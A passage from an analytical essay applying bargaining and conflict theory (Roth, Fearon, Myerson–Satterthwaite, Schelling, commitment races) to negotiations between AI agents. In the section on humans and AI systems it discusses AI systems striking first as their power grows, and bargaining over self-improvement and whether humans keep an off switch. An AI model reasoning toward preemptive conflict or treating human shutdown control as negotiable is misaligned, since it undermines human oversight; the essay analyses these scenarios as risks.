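Disagreement was most common, at 33 per cent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes, and that player did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. If the $20 player expressed doubt that the other prize was only $5, the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was sincere or a bluff.

Roth concludes that these results are consistent with rational players who correctly weigh better terms against a higher risk of deadlock, so the deadlocks need not be due to stubbornness. Where players did not know what their opponents had learned, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but they reached agreement less often. The two effects cancelled out, so on average these players would have done no better by bargaining like the players who knew less.

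*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains how rational players could hold on to rival standards. In the paper's game, each player first demands a share of the tickets. If the demands are incompatible, each player then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to repeat its demand or accept what the other offered. Suppose the player with the larger prize demands 50 per cent and the other demands 80. The first player can accept 20 for certain, or repeat its demand and hope the other gives in. It should repeat if it thinks the second player is less than 60 per cent likely to stand firm, because a 40 per cent chance of getting 50 is worth 20. By the same reasoning, the second player should repeat if it thinks the first is less than 37.5 per cent likely to stand firm. If each thinks the other is only 30 per cent likely to stand firm, both repeat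 their demands and get nothing.

To test whether expectations have this effect, Roth and Schoumaker had people with prizes of $40 and $10 play the game 25 times. In the first 15 rounds, two groups unknowingly played against computer programs, which promoted a 20–80 division in one group and a 50–50 division in the other. A control group played only against people. In the last ten rounds, everyone played against people and could see how their opponents had recently behaved. When they reached agreement, the $40 players got on average 27 per cent of the tickets in the 20–80 group, 50 per cent in the 50–50 group and 43 per cent in the control group. These differences persisted across the ten rounds, although all three groups were playing the same game.

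The two trained groups each had 9 disagreements in 50 games, and the control group had 15. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is what we'd expect if shared experience helps people agree.

An agent that cared only about its own share, and not about how much money its opponent expected to win, might still demand 80 per cent of the tickets if past opponents had given it that much. Two such agents with different histories could deadlock just as the human players did. Agents might also recognise different standards from people. In another of Roth's experiments, players knew how many chips their opponent's prize contained but not what the chips were worth. They still divided the tickets about equally, so unequal prizes in chips did not suggest a second standard to people as unequal prizes in dollars had. Agents that know bargaining theory might instead find Nash's solution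 or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution obvious, and these two can select different divisions.

### Waiting for the deadline

Negotiators often settle only at the last moment. In one sample of lawsuits, the parties settled 70 per cent of cases in the 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day itself. Roth and his colleagues found a similar concentration of agreements near the time limit in their lottery-ticket experiments. Changing the details of the game affected this concentration much less than it affected the terms of the agreements.

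Tight deadlines also make people more likely to fail to agree. Karagözoğlu and Kocher found in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* that time pressure hardly changed people's opening proposals or concessions but led to more disagreements and fewer equal splits. The effect on disagreements was stronger for pairs whose opening proposals were further apart.

AI agents should avoid some of these failures. They can exchange thousands of offers in the time a person takes to type one, and they need not panic or misjudge the time left. But if there is no penalty for waiting until the deadline, even a perfectly rational agent has a reason to wait. The end of the negotiation becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side makes the last possible offer and the other must accept it or get nothing, and each agent would prefer to make that offer. If both wait until there is time for only one simultaneous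 demand each, they are playing the Nash demand game, where rational players with accurate beliefs can still make incompatible demands.

### What refusal protects

Suppose two agents that care only about their own shares play the ultimatum game for 100 units, and the smallest possible offer is 1 unit. The responder will accept any positive offer and the proposer knows this, so the proposer offers 1. These agents always reach a deal, but the responder gets almost nothing.

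We can roughly compare this with the human averages that Oosterbeek and colleagues report. People reach agreement about 84 per cent of the time, so a pair gets about 84 units on average. The responder gets at least 34 of these (84 per cent of the average offer of 40.4), and probably more, because people mostly refuse low offers. Replacing both people with selfish agents would raise the total by about 16 units, but the responder would get over 30 fewer, while the proposer would get 99 instead of about 50.

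Refusing an offer costs a human responder money, but proposers offer so much partly because they expect low offers to be refused. People's anger at unfair treatment works as a commitment because it makes the threat of refusal believable. A purely selfish responder would have no reason to carry out that threat.

Fear of refusal only partly explains why proposers in the ultimatum game offer as much as they do. In a variant called the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, yet 64 per cent of proposers still give something. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) discusses how hard it is to separate fairness from fear in ultimatum offers. A selfish proposer has no sense of fairness, though, so only fear of refusal would keep its offers up.

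The protection that fairness offers also depends on what the parties know. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, the buyer's and seller's shares in an ultimatum game differed by about 10 percentage points when both knew how much there was to divide, and by roughly twice that when either did not know.

The selfish responder does badly because the proposer knows that it will accept anything. If proposers could not tell it apart from a person, they would offer it about 40 units, and it would earn more than a human responder because it would also accept the low offers that people refuse. But this advantage would disappear once proposers learned how it behaved, which might not take long if many copies of the agent were bargaining at once.

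An agent that cares only about its share might therefore want to commit in advance to refusing low offers, and some researchers have proposed deliberate rules for doing this. Experiments with people suggest that such commitments also make agreement less likely. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when experimenters asked responders to state their minimum before seeing an offer, proposers offered more, but the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher.

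If the proposer knows the responder's minimum exactly and is free to respond to it, the two will not deadlock. A responder certain to refuse anything below 40 will get 40. But by the same reasoning, a responder certain to refuse anything below 80 will get 80, unless the proposer has already bound itself to keep more than 20.

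## Hidden information and unenforceable promises

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how two rational states could end up fighting, leaving aside explanations such as anger and misjudgement. Because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to agree on the same result without fighting, and they know this beforehand. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from finding a settlement that both preferred. It isn't enough to show that one side expected to gain from fighting, or that no world government existed to stop it.

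Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational parties fail to reach a peaceful settlement. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Neither problem depends on human psychology, and both can prevent a sale or a merger as easily as a peace agreement. Whether advanced AI would remove these problems is a separate question for each.

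### The settlement that both sides prefer

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a simple version of the bargaining model that Fearon made standard. Suppose A and B both claim 100 units, and a fight would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner. With an even chance of winning, each side expects 40 units from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. If A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, A expects 24 and B expects 56, so both prefer any split that gives A between 24 and 44. In each case the range of acceptable splits is 20 units wide, equal to the amount a fight would destroy.

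Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He thought this a weaker explanation of war, because the parties can usually add a side payment, take turns or draw lots. If each side has an even chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 40 units to each, while a coin toss for all 100 is worth 50. AI agents could easily arrange a lottery they both trusted, for instance by using a natural source of randomness, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

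### Hidden strength

As in the lawsuit example, too much optimism can rule out a settlement, for instance if A and B each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Fearon argues that rational leaders would disagree like this only because each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't. They could try to resolve the disagreement by talking, but each would get better terms by exaggerating.

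Suppose B is either strong, with a 70 per cent chance of beating A, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance, and only B knows which. A fight is worth 56 units to a strong B and 24 to a weak B. A makes one final offer. If A offers 56, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 44. If A offers 24, a weak B accepts and A keeps 76, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 24 on average. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 to A, which is more than 44, so A makes it, knowing that it will start a fight half the time.

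A strong B would like to tell A that it is strong and avoid the fight. But a weak B would make the same claim, so A has no reason to believe it. Greater intelligence doesn't help either of them, because A has already made the best decision it can with its information.

Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AI systems. Benchmark scores don't show how likely a system is to win a conflict, nobody has fought such a war, and researchers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals. Humans and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein therefore recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include them. Two AI systems might find it easier to agree on each side's chance of winning, particularly if they came from the same developer and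 analysed evidence in the same way, but they would still have a reason to bluff.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, for a simple kind of sale, no negotiating procedure can avoid all of these failures, even one more sophisticated than a single final offer.

A seller owns an item that a buyer may want. Each knows its own valuation of the item but not the other's. The two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a sale makes sense. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can ensure a sale in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. They assumed that both parties take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and that no outsider puts in money.

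The uniform case shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (what the seller gives up by parting with the item) each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If d is the gap v − c, its probability density for positive values is 1 − d. If the parties traded whenever v was above c, their average total gain would be

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

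To get this gain, a procedure has to give both parties a reason to be honest. The buyer will report v honestly if it pays c, since it then buys exactly when the item is worth more to it than the price. The seller will report c honestly if it receives v. Somebody then has to cover the difference between the two payments, at an average cost of 1/6, which is the entire gain from trade. Any other payments that keep both parties honest and willing to take part need at least as large a subsidy, and two parties bargaining alone have nobody to provide it.

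Without a subsidy, the best procedure lets the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with a possible 0.167. The parties lose about 16 per cent of the possible gain and 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades. The second percentage is larger because the lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

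A simple procedure can do this well. Both parties write down a price simultaneously, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v writes 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c writes 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.7 therefore writes 0.55, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 writes about 0.58. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.6, because each risks losing the sale to try to get a better price.

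The theorem doesn't apply if the parties already know that a sale would benefit both of them. If every possible buyer valued the item at more than 0.6 and every possible seller at less than 0.4, they could fix a price of 0.5 in advance and always trade. But parties may not use a procedure even if it would prevent failure. In the example of hidden strength, a standing rule that gave B 56 units would have prevented every fight, but A still preferred to gamble.

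Lost sales of this kind happen in real markets. The economist Bradley Larsen estimated how much buyers and sellers valued cars from records of bargaining at wholesale used-car auctions. He found that many talks failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Experienced dealers do much of this trading, so it's hard to attribute the failures to naivety.

### AI agents that negotiate at almost no cost

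Some writers expect AI agents to make negotiation so cheap that people can settle disputes they now leave to governments or put up with. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. In one of Krier's examples, an agent for a family whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street. Each truck's agent immediately works out whether to pay or take another route. Krier suggests that a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies.

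Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to dramatically reduce the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. In classic bargaining models, people settle partly because their time is scarce, but an AI agent is limited mainly by computing power. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 holiday rental and talks to many owners at once.

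Reducing the cost of negotiation would probably allow many deals that otherwise wouldn't happen. If two people would each gain $5 from an agreement that takes an hour to negotiate, and they value that hour at $20, they won't bother, but their agents could. The theorem, however, already assumes that negotiation costs nothing. The buyer and seller can exchange as many messages as they like, instantly, and even use an impartial mediator. The 16 per cent loss in the uniform case remains even under these conditions.

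Negotiating with many sellers at once also helps. A buyer's agent that fails with one seller can try a thousand others, and a seller with that many competitors has less to gain from overstating its cost. This is a good reason for optimism about holiday rentals and used cars. There is much less reason for optimism about two national AI projects negotiating over computing power, because neither can turn to a different rival if the talks fail.

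Krier discusses people who overstate their price, using the example of a developer who needs every nearby homeowner to agree to a new building. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by being honest, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. This holds for a homeowner whose figure doesn't affect the price. But if one common price must satisfy everyone, the homeowner with the highest minimum sets that price and can raise it by exaggerating.

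Krier's further safeguards would discourage homeowners from exaggerating. They might have to pay a tax based on the price they claim, or compensate everyone who loses out when they block a project. Both rules could work, but they drop the theorem's condition that a homeowner can refuse the deal and be left as they were. A city government has the authority to impose such rules, but two sovereign states or two powerful AI systems might have nobody above them to do so.

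AI could also make it harder for negotiators to keep secrets in the first place. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) describes software that infers a negotiator's interests from past behaviour, checks claims about alternatives against public information, and may detect lies from facial movements. Eidenmüller thinks that if this showed both parties the full range of acceptable deals, they might quickly split the difference.

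Better guesses would reduce the losses, though they might not remove them. Suppose both parties in the uniform case learned from data analysis that v and c each lay between 0.45 and 0.55. They would then trade whenever the gap was at least 0.025, instead of 0.25. They would still lose about 16 per cent of the possible gain, but that gain would be only a tenth as large, so the missed trades would matter less.

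Eidenmüller doubts that both sides will be equally well informed. Large businesses have more data and can afford specialised software, so they may learn far more about their counterparts than the reverse. In the uniform case, a seller that knew v exactly could demand a price just below it. The parties would then trade whenever v exceeded c and achieve the full 1/6, but the seller would get almost all of it. A buyer's agent has good reason to resist this, and Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices.

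Automating a negotiation may still leave the parties knowing little about each other, as an early commercial system shows. In 2022 Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. Eidenmüller reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the participating suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending it negotiated. It offered suppliers a fixed menu of trades, such as a longer notice period in exchange for a discount, and Walmart learned about their preferences from their choices. These figures don't show how many of the other 36 per cent could have reached a deal that suited both sides.

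### Disclosure that the other side can check

A strong B could avoid the fight with A if it could prove its strength. Suppose B can open its bases to inspectors whom a weak B could not fool. Once strong countries do this, A will assume that any country that refuses inspection is weak. The same logic works with many levels of strength. The strongest type reveals itself, so A assumes that any country that stays silent is at best the second-strongest type. That type then reveals itself too, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling, and it can remove private information without any formal agreement to share it.

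Unravelling can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if the other side isn't sure that a silent party could have disclosed anything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes another obstacle: a country that lets inspectors measure its strength may also have to show them its weak point.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that B has a weak point at one of two sites. If A attacks the right site, A gains 10 units and B loses 30, but if A attacks the wrong one, A loses 15. A would lose 2.5 units on average by guessing, so it attacks neither site. If a strong B admits inspectors, A learns that B is strong and offers it 56 units, but A also learns where the weak point is and attacks it, leaving B with 26. If B refuses inspection, it gets the low offer and fights, which is worth 56 units to it. A strong B therefore refuses inspection, and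 the two sides fight a war that destroys 20 units.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a commitment device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device before revealing anything. B's device might reveal B's strength and weak point only if A's device binds A to leave the weak point alone and to offer a strong B 66 units. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and acts to hold down A's payoff. With these devices, a strong B gets 66 units and A keeps 34, so each is 10 units better off than in a war.

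The same idea removes the inefficiency in the uniform case. The buyer's and seller's devices could prove v and c to each other, then trade at the midpoint whenever v is higher. This would raise the average gain from 9/64 to the full 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still holds, but it concerns parties that can misreport their valuations, and here a party must prove its valuation to trade.

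Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind. If a feasible outcome gives each party at least as much as it could expect if the others did their best to punish it, some set of conditional devices makes that outcome an equilibrium. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. The result guarantees that good equilibria exist, but not that the parties will reach one. Two devices that never trade are also in equilibrium with each other. The devices in the proof also recognise only the exact devices they expect, so a device set to trade only at the midpoint would punish one set to trade only at a price slightly closer to v.

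Replacing the abstract devices with programs that run one another makes some progress on this second difficulty. Each program checks whether the other would disclose its information and play its part of the deal, so the other doesn't need to be an exact copy. Because each is checking what the other would do, the checks could go on forever, so each program has a small chance of cooperating without a full check. A dishonest program can exploit that chance, but only slightly. Both programs still need to be aiming for the same deal.

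The conditions for this are demanding. Each party must be able to prove its exact private information, and the parties must start with the same probabilities about what that information might be. Each must also show that the code it reveals controls its behaviour. Revealing the code may immediately give away a party's secrets, which may be stored in it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that would delete its contents if any copy tried to send out something an agent had refused to disclose.

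Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had this degree of transparency. They add that a neural network's commitments may be hidden in its parameters, so agents from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

Conditional disclosure is also limited when an agent bargains for somebody else. A seller's agent could prove that its instructions put the item's cost at 0.5, but the owner might have told it 0.5 when the true cost was 0.3. Inspecting the agent can't reveal the lie, because the agent has only the false figure. Conditional disclosure therefore looks more promising for facts stored in machines, such as an AI system's own goals or abilities, than for what a human principal privately wants.

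### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose now that A and B know everything about each other. They can still end up fighting if the balance of power is about to change and nobody can enforce their agreements.

Suppose A and B are disputing 1,000 units, of which 100 can be used now and 900 later. If they fight now, the winner takes all 1,000, and B has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If they wait until the 100 units are gone and then fight over the remaining 900, B's chance falls to 20 per cent. Each side loses 50 units in a fight, whenever it happens.

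Fighting now is worth 450 units to B, which is half of 1,000 less the 50 lost in fighting. A can offer B all 100 of the present units to keep the peace. But once B is weaker, a fight will be worth only 130 to it (20 per cent of 900, less 50), so A will need to give it no more than that. B therefore attacks, because the best peaceful offer it can believe is worth only 230 (100 now and 130 later).

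A war now also leaves A with 450 units, so both sides would do better with 500 each. A could promise B the 100 present units and 400 of the later ones. But when the time came, A could give B only 130, and B would have to accept it. B can foresee this, so the promise is worth nothing to B today, even if A intends to keep it.

Surprisingly, making war more expensive may not help. If a fight costs B some amount k, then fighting now is worth 500 − k and the best peaceful offer is worth 280 − k. B attacks in either case, because a higher cost also reduces what A has to pay later. (This holds until k reaches 180, when A can pay B nothing later on. Even then B would still attack unless the cost exceeded 400.)

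A smaller change in power would not lead to war. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, the best peaceful offer would be worth 505 − k, and B would accept it. War becomes a risk when the fall is too large for A to make up for with what it can hand over now. This supports Fearon's view that rational states fight preventive wars because of a commitment problem, not simply because one of them is growing stronger.

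### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies this reasoning to humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly equal power. He expects the AI side to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power. New abilities may also appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. Humans might then want to act before they fall too far behind, and the AI systems might anticipate this and strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about states racing to build superintelligence, and presents commitment problems as a greater danger than private information.

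Some concessions would change the balance of power. Goldstein's historical example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Humans and AI systems might have similar disputes over whether the systems may improve themselves, or whether humans may keep an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it would shift some power.

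That seems too pessimistic. In the example above, B could accept a small shift because A could compensate it immediately. Goldstein himself cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift. The two sides might agree to many small improvements, with a payment before each one. This would not work if capabilities jumped unpredictably, or if one side could secretly improve faster than it had agreed to.

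Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out runaway self-improvement, which would address the cause directly by making the human side's chances fall less. He also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that both sides gain more from trade and lose more by fighting. The worked example suggests that these rights would help less than one might expect against a preventive attack. If war would destroy the same amount of trade now and later, the extra loss cancels out in B's comparison. Trade would help more if it gave the weaker side a continuing source of income that the stronger side had no reason to take away.

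### Binding contracts

If a court could enforce A's promise of 400 later units, B would have no reason to attack. Krier proposes that AI agents use reputation systems and automated escrow, which holds a payment until a contract's terms are met. This could make enforcement cheap enough for very small deals. He still thinks the state must enforce contracts, but accepts that the state itself is a problem, because rulers with nobody above them can't bind themselves not to abuse their power later.

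His answer is that open records and automated auditing would make such abuses riskier for a government. This should restrain officials who fear exposure or need the public's cooperation, but it would do less to restrain a party that had become strong enough to ignore both. In the example, A could put 400 of the later units into escrow today, but this would protect B only if A remained unable to break into the escrow after growing stronger. Likewise, a contract enforced by a court can solve the problem of shifting power only if the court can still enforce it against the party that has grown stronger.

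If agent A instead binds itself to a deal with agent B by changing its own goals, the commitment has to survive as A becomes more capable. If A's developer replaces it with a more capable model next year, B needs to know that the new model will have the same commitment and that nobody will remove it through retraining.

### A jointly built successor

The parties could also build one AI system that acts for both of them and give it control of whatever they were fighting over. If neither can later seize the system or switch it off, changes in their relative power no longer matter. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how such a system would have to behave.

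An obvious design gives each party's utility a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum. Critch showed that this can miss possible gains when the parties have different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither changes their mind.

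If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. They would both prefer the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each then expects 27. This is a bet that both expect to win. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights, it scores an even split at 20 and giving one person the whole cake at 15, whatever colour it sees, so it always splits the cake.

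Critch proved that a Pareto-efficient machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and keep adjusting the parties' weights according to how well those beliefs predicted what the machine observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to the cake looking red while Bob gives it 0.1. If the cake does look red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for cutting it in half.

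This suggests a way to use the optimism that rules out an ordinary settlement. Two sides that each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war expect 56 units from fighting it. If they could agree on a harmless test that each thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, their machine could give all 100 units to the winner. Each side would then expect 70 units without a war. Both would have to accept the test as fair, and the loser would get nothing.

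Losing such bets could make an agreement much harder to keep. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the machine makes ten observations. If one party gave each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gave each 0.5, their weights would now be about 86 and 14 per cent. Both agreed to this arrangement because each expected to do well, but the party that did badly now has a strong reason to attack the machine or demand a new deal. The machine's protection has to be strong enough to withstand either.

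The parties also need to trust each other before the joint machine exists, because either could hide a flaw in it or secretly build a rival system in the meantime. Critch's theorem assumes that both parties already know the machine's policy and each other's beliefs. He lists the incentive to lie as an unsolved problem, since a party might exaggerate how well it would do without the deal to get a higher starting weight. A joint machine can therefore make promises enforceable without solving the problem of private information.

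Verified disclosure might deal with that, but the parties would still have to choose the starting weights. Critch's theorem doesn't determine these, since even a machine that served only Alice would be Pareto-efficient. If each party insists on 60 per cent of the weight, they won't build the machine, even if they know everything about each other and it would reliably keep their agreement.

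## Commitment to incompatible demands

A rational agent may insist on 60 per cent of a surplus because insisting can win it a larger share. In the preventive war example, a binding commitment would have helped both sides by letting A make a promise that B could trust. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a demand. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they can deadlock even when neither has any secrets and every agreement is enforceable.

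### The power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how a negotiation ends when both sides know everything about each other. There is a range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal, so at any price in it, at least one side would have conceded more to get a deal, and the other knows it. Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom to concede.

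A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows that this is false. The buyer can make it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price.

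The seller can still offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would collect nothing at that price. This tactic may not work against an AI agent that has rewritten its own goals, because there is no third party to pay off.

Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives. If those demands are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one. A bargainer known to be out of reach has an advantage here, since nobody can deter him by committing first.

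### Commitments that may not hold

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model in 1982. In the version in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down. With probability q the penalty exceeds the whole surplus, so the player is stuck with its demand. Otherwise there is no penalty. A player that backs down gets what the other has offered, and if both back down, they also split whatever is left over. In politics, the penalty might be the votes a leader would lose by retreating from a public promise.

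When one player asks for 50, the other can sometimes gain by asking for more. Suppose q is 1/4, and A asks for 65 while B asks for 50. If B can back down, it should, because backing down is worth 40.6 units on average and holding out is worth 37.5. A will also back down if it can. A then gets 65 if only A is stuck, 50 if only B is stuck, 57.5 if neither is, and nothing if both are. A averages 53.9 units, which is more than an even split would give it, despite a one-in-sixteen chance of getting nothing.

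B faces the same temptation. Crawford showed that when q is below one-half, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. Dutta adds that for any q there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability q², which is 81 per cent when q is 0.9.

These results depend on commitments being all or nothing. Dutta also studies a case in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A bolder demand then makes resistance more likely, because it leaves the other player less to gain by conceding. If both players face the same cost, they never disagree in equilibrium. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* likewise models concession as costly but possible, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. This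 is less reassuring for AI agents, which may be able to make all-or-nothing commitments more easily than people can.

### Bargainers who may be obstinate

A bargainer can also gain by pretending to be committed to a demand. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. A rational bargainer can imitate an obstinate one. If it gives way, it reveals that it was pretending and gets no more than the other side has offered. Each side therefore holds out, hoping the other will give way first.

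Suppose both agents demand 60 units and discount the future at 4 per cent a year. An agent can give way and take 40 now. Waiting costs it 4 per cent of 40, or 1.6 units a year, but it gains 20 units if the other agent gives way. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving way when the other has an 8 per cent chance of giving way each year, because 8 per cent of 20 is 1.6. In equilibrium, both rational agents time their concessions so that each faces exactly this chance. The general formula is

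λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where λ₁ is the yearly rate at which the first agent gives way, a₁ and a₂ are the two demands as fractions of the surplus, and r₂ is the second agent's discount rate.

At these rates, half of all such standoffs would last more than four years. A rational agent expects an outcome worth 40 units today, the same as if it had given way at the start, so two such agents together lose 20 of the 100 units to delay. Faster communication doesn't help, because Abreu and Gul show that when both sides can make offers frequently, the result doesn't depend on the details of the procedure. It depends on how patient the agents are, and more patient agents hold out for longer.

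A quick agreement is more likely if one agent asks for less. Suppose one demands 50 and the other 60, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. The agent demanding 50 gives way at a rate of 20 per cent a year and the other at 16 per cent. The longer neither gives way, the more likely it is that each is obstinate, and this likelihood rises faster for the agent demanding 50 because it gives way at the higher rate. The agent demanding 60 can foresee this, so it gives way immediately about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance of obstinacy is one in a million, that figure rises to about 94 per cent.

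Abreu and Gul prove that as obstinacy becomes rare, delay disappears and, if there are enough obstinate types to imitate, the agents' shares approach those in Rubinstein's model with rapid offers. However, obstinacy may not be rare among AI agents, because a developer who wanted an inflexible negotiator could build one.

### Binding oneself to 60 of 100

A simpler example isolates the decision to commit. Two agents are dividing 100 units, and each must either commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible, without knowing the other's choice. Two flexible agents get 50 each. A flexible agent that meets a committed one accepts the remaining 40. Two committed agents get nothing. The table gives the first agent's payoff.

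| First agent | Other agent stays flexible | Other agent binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Binds itself to 60 | 60 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the first agent assigns to the other binding itself. Then

- binding is worth 60(1 − p);
- staying flexible is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p.

Binding is better when 60 − 60p is greater than 50 − 10p, or when p is below 0.2. An agent that puts p at 0.1 expects 54 units from binding itself and 49 from staying flexible. If both agents put p at 0.1, both bind themselves and get nothing.

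Each agent could reasonably have believed that the other would probably stay flexible, perhaps because nine in ten of the agents it had met before did. Each had also allowed for the chance that the other would not, and in this case neither did.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* separates two standards for judging such a choice. A strategy is optimal *ex ante* if it is the best choice given what the agent knows when it chooses, and optimal *ex post* if it turns out to have been the best choice. In the example, binding was optimal ex ante for both agents. Ex post, each would have done better by staying flexible, and both would have preferred any split that gave each of them something.

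Fearon's puzzle has a simple answer in this example. Each agent chose between a gamble and a safer option, rather than between a settlement and a fight, and the gamble had the higher expected value. They deadlocked because each made an individually reasonable choice and they could not coordinate.

As in the Nash demand game, correct beliefs don't remove the problem. If both agents behave alike and their beliefs are correct, each binds itself with a probability of 0.2, and both do so 4 per cent of the time. In the two other familiar equilibria, only one agent demands 60, but nothing determines which agent that is. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) describes bargaining as essentially a coordination problem in which the players' beliefs matter most.

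Suppose that conflict is less destructive and leaves each agent with 30 units. Binding is then worth 60(1 − p) + 30p, or 60 − 30p, which is more than the 50 − 10p from staying flexible whenever p is below 0.5. An agent that puts p at 0.4 would have stayed flexible before, because binding was worth 36 units and flexibility 46. Binding is now worth 48, so the agent binds itself.

Making conflict less harmful can therefore make it more common. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, the chance of a deadlock rises from 4 to 25 per cent, and each agent's average payoff falls from 48 to 45. The same arithmetic suggests that an AI system would be dangerous to bargain with if it loses little from conflict, by its own values, or is very confident that others will give way, because it then has less reason to hold back.

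### Commitment races

In the example, both agents had to decide at the same moment. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that can choose when to commit. He is concerned with agents that judge an action only by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Like the selfish responder in the ultimatum game, such an agent will take the 40 units left by an opponent that has already bound itself to 60. (It might refuse if giving in would invite more demands from others, but Kokotajlo thinks the stakes will sometimes be too high for that to matter.)

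Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. It also has a reason not to find out whether the other has already done so, because it would give way if it knew. Kokotajlo doesn't mean "before" in clock time. If one agent binds itself on Monday and the other does so on Tuesday without having heard about the first commitment, they are in the same position as Schelling's two letter writers.

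Working out an opponent's commitment by reasoning can hurt an agent as much as observing it, because knowing about the commitment will make the agent give way. Kokotajlo worries that agents will therefore commit too early, when they still understand little about each other or about bargaining. They would all be better off if they all waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing sooner.

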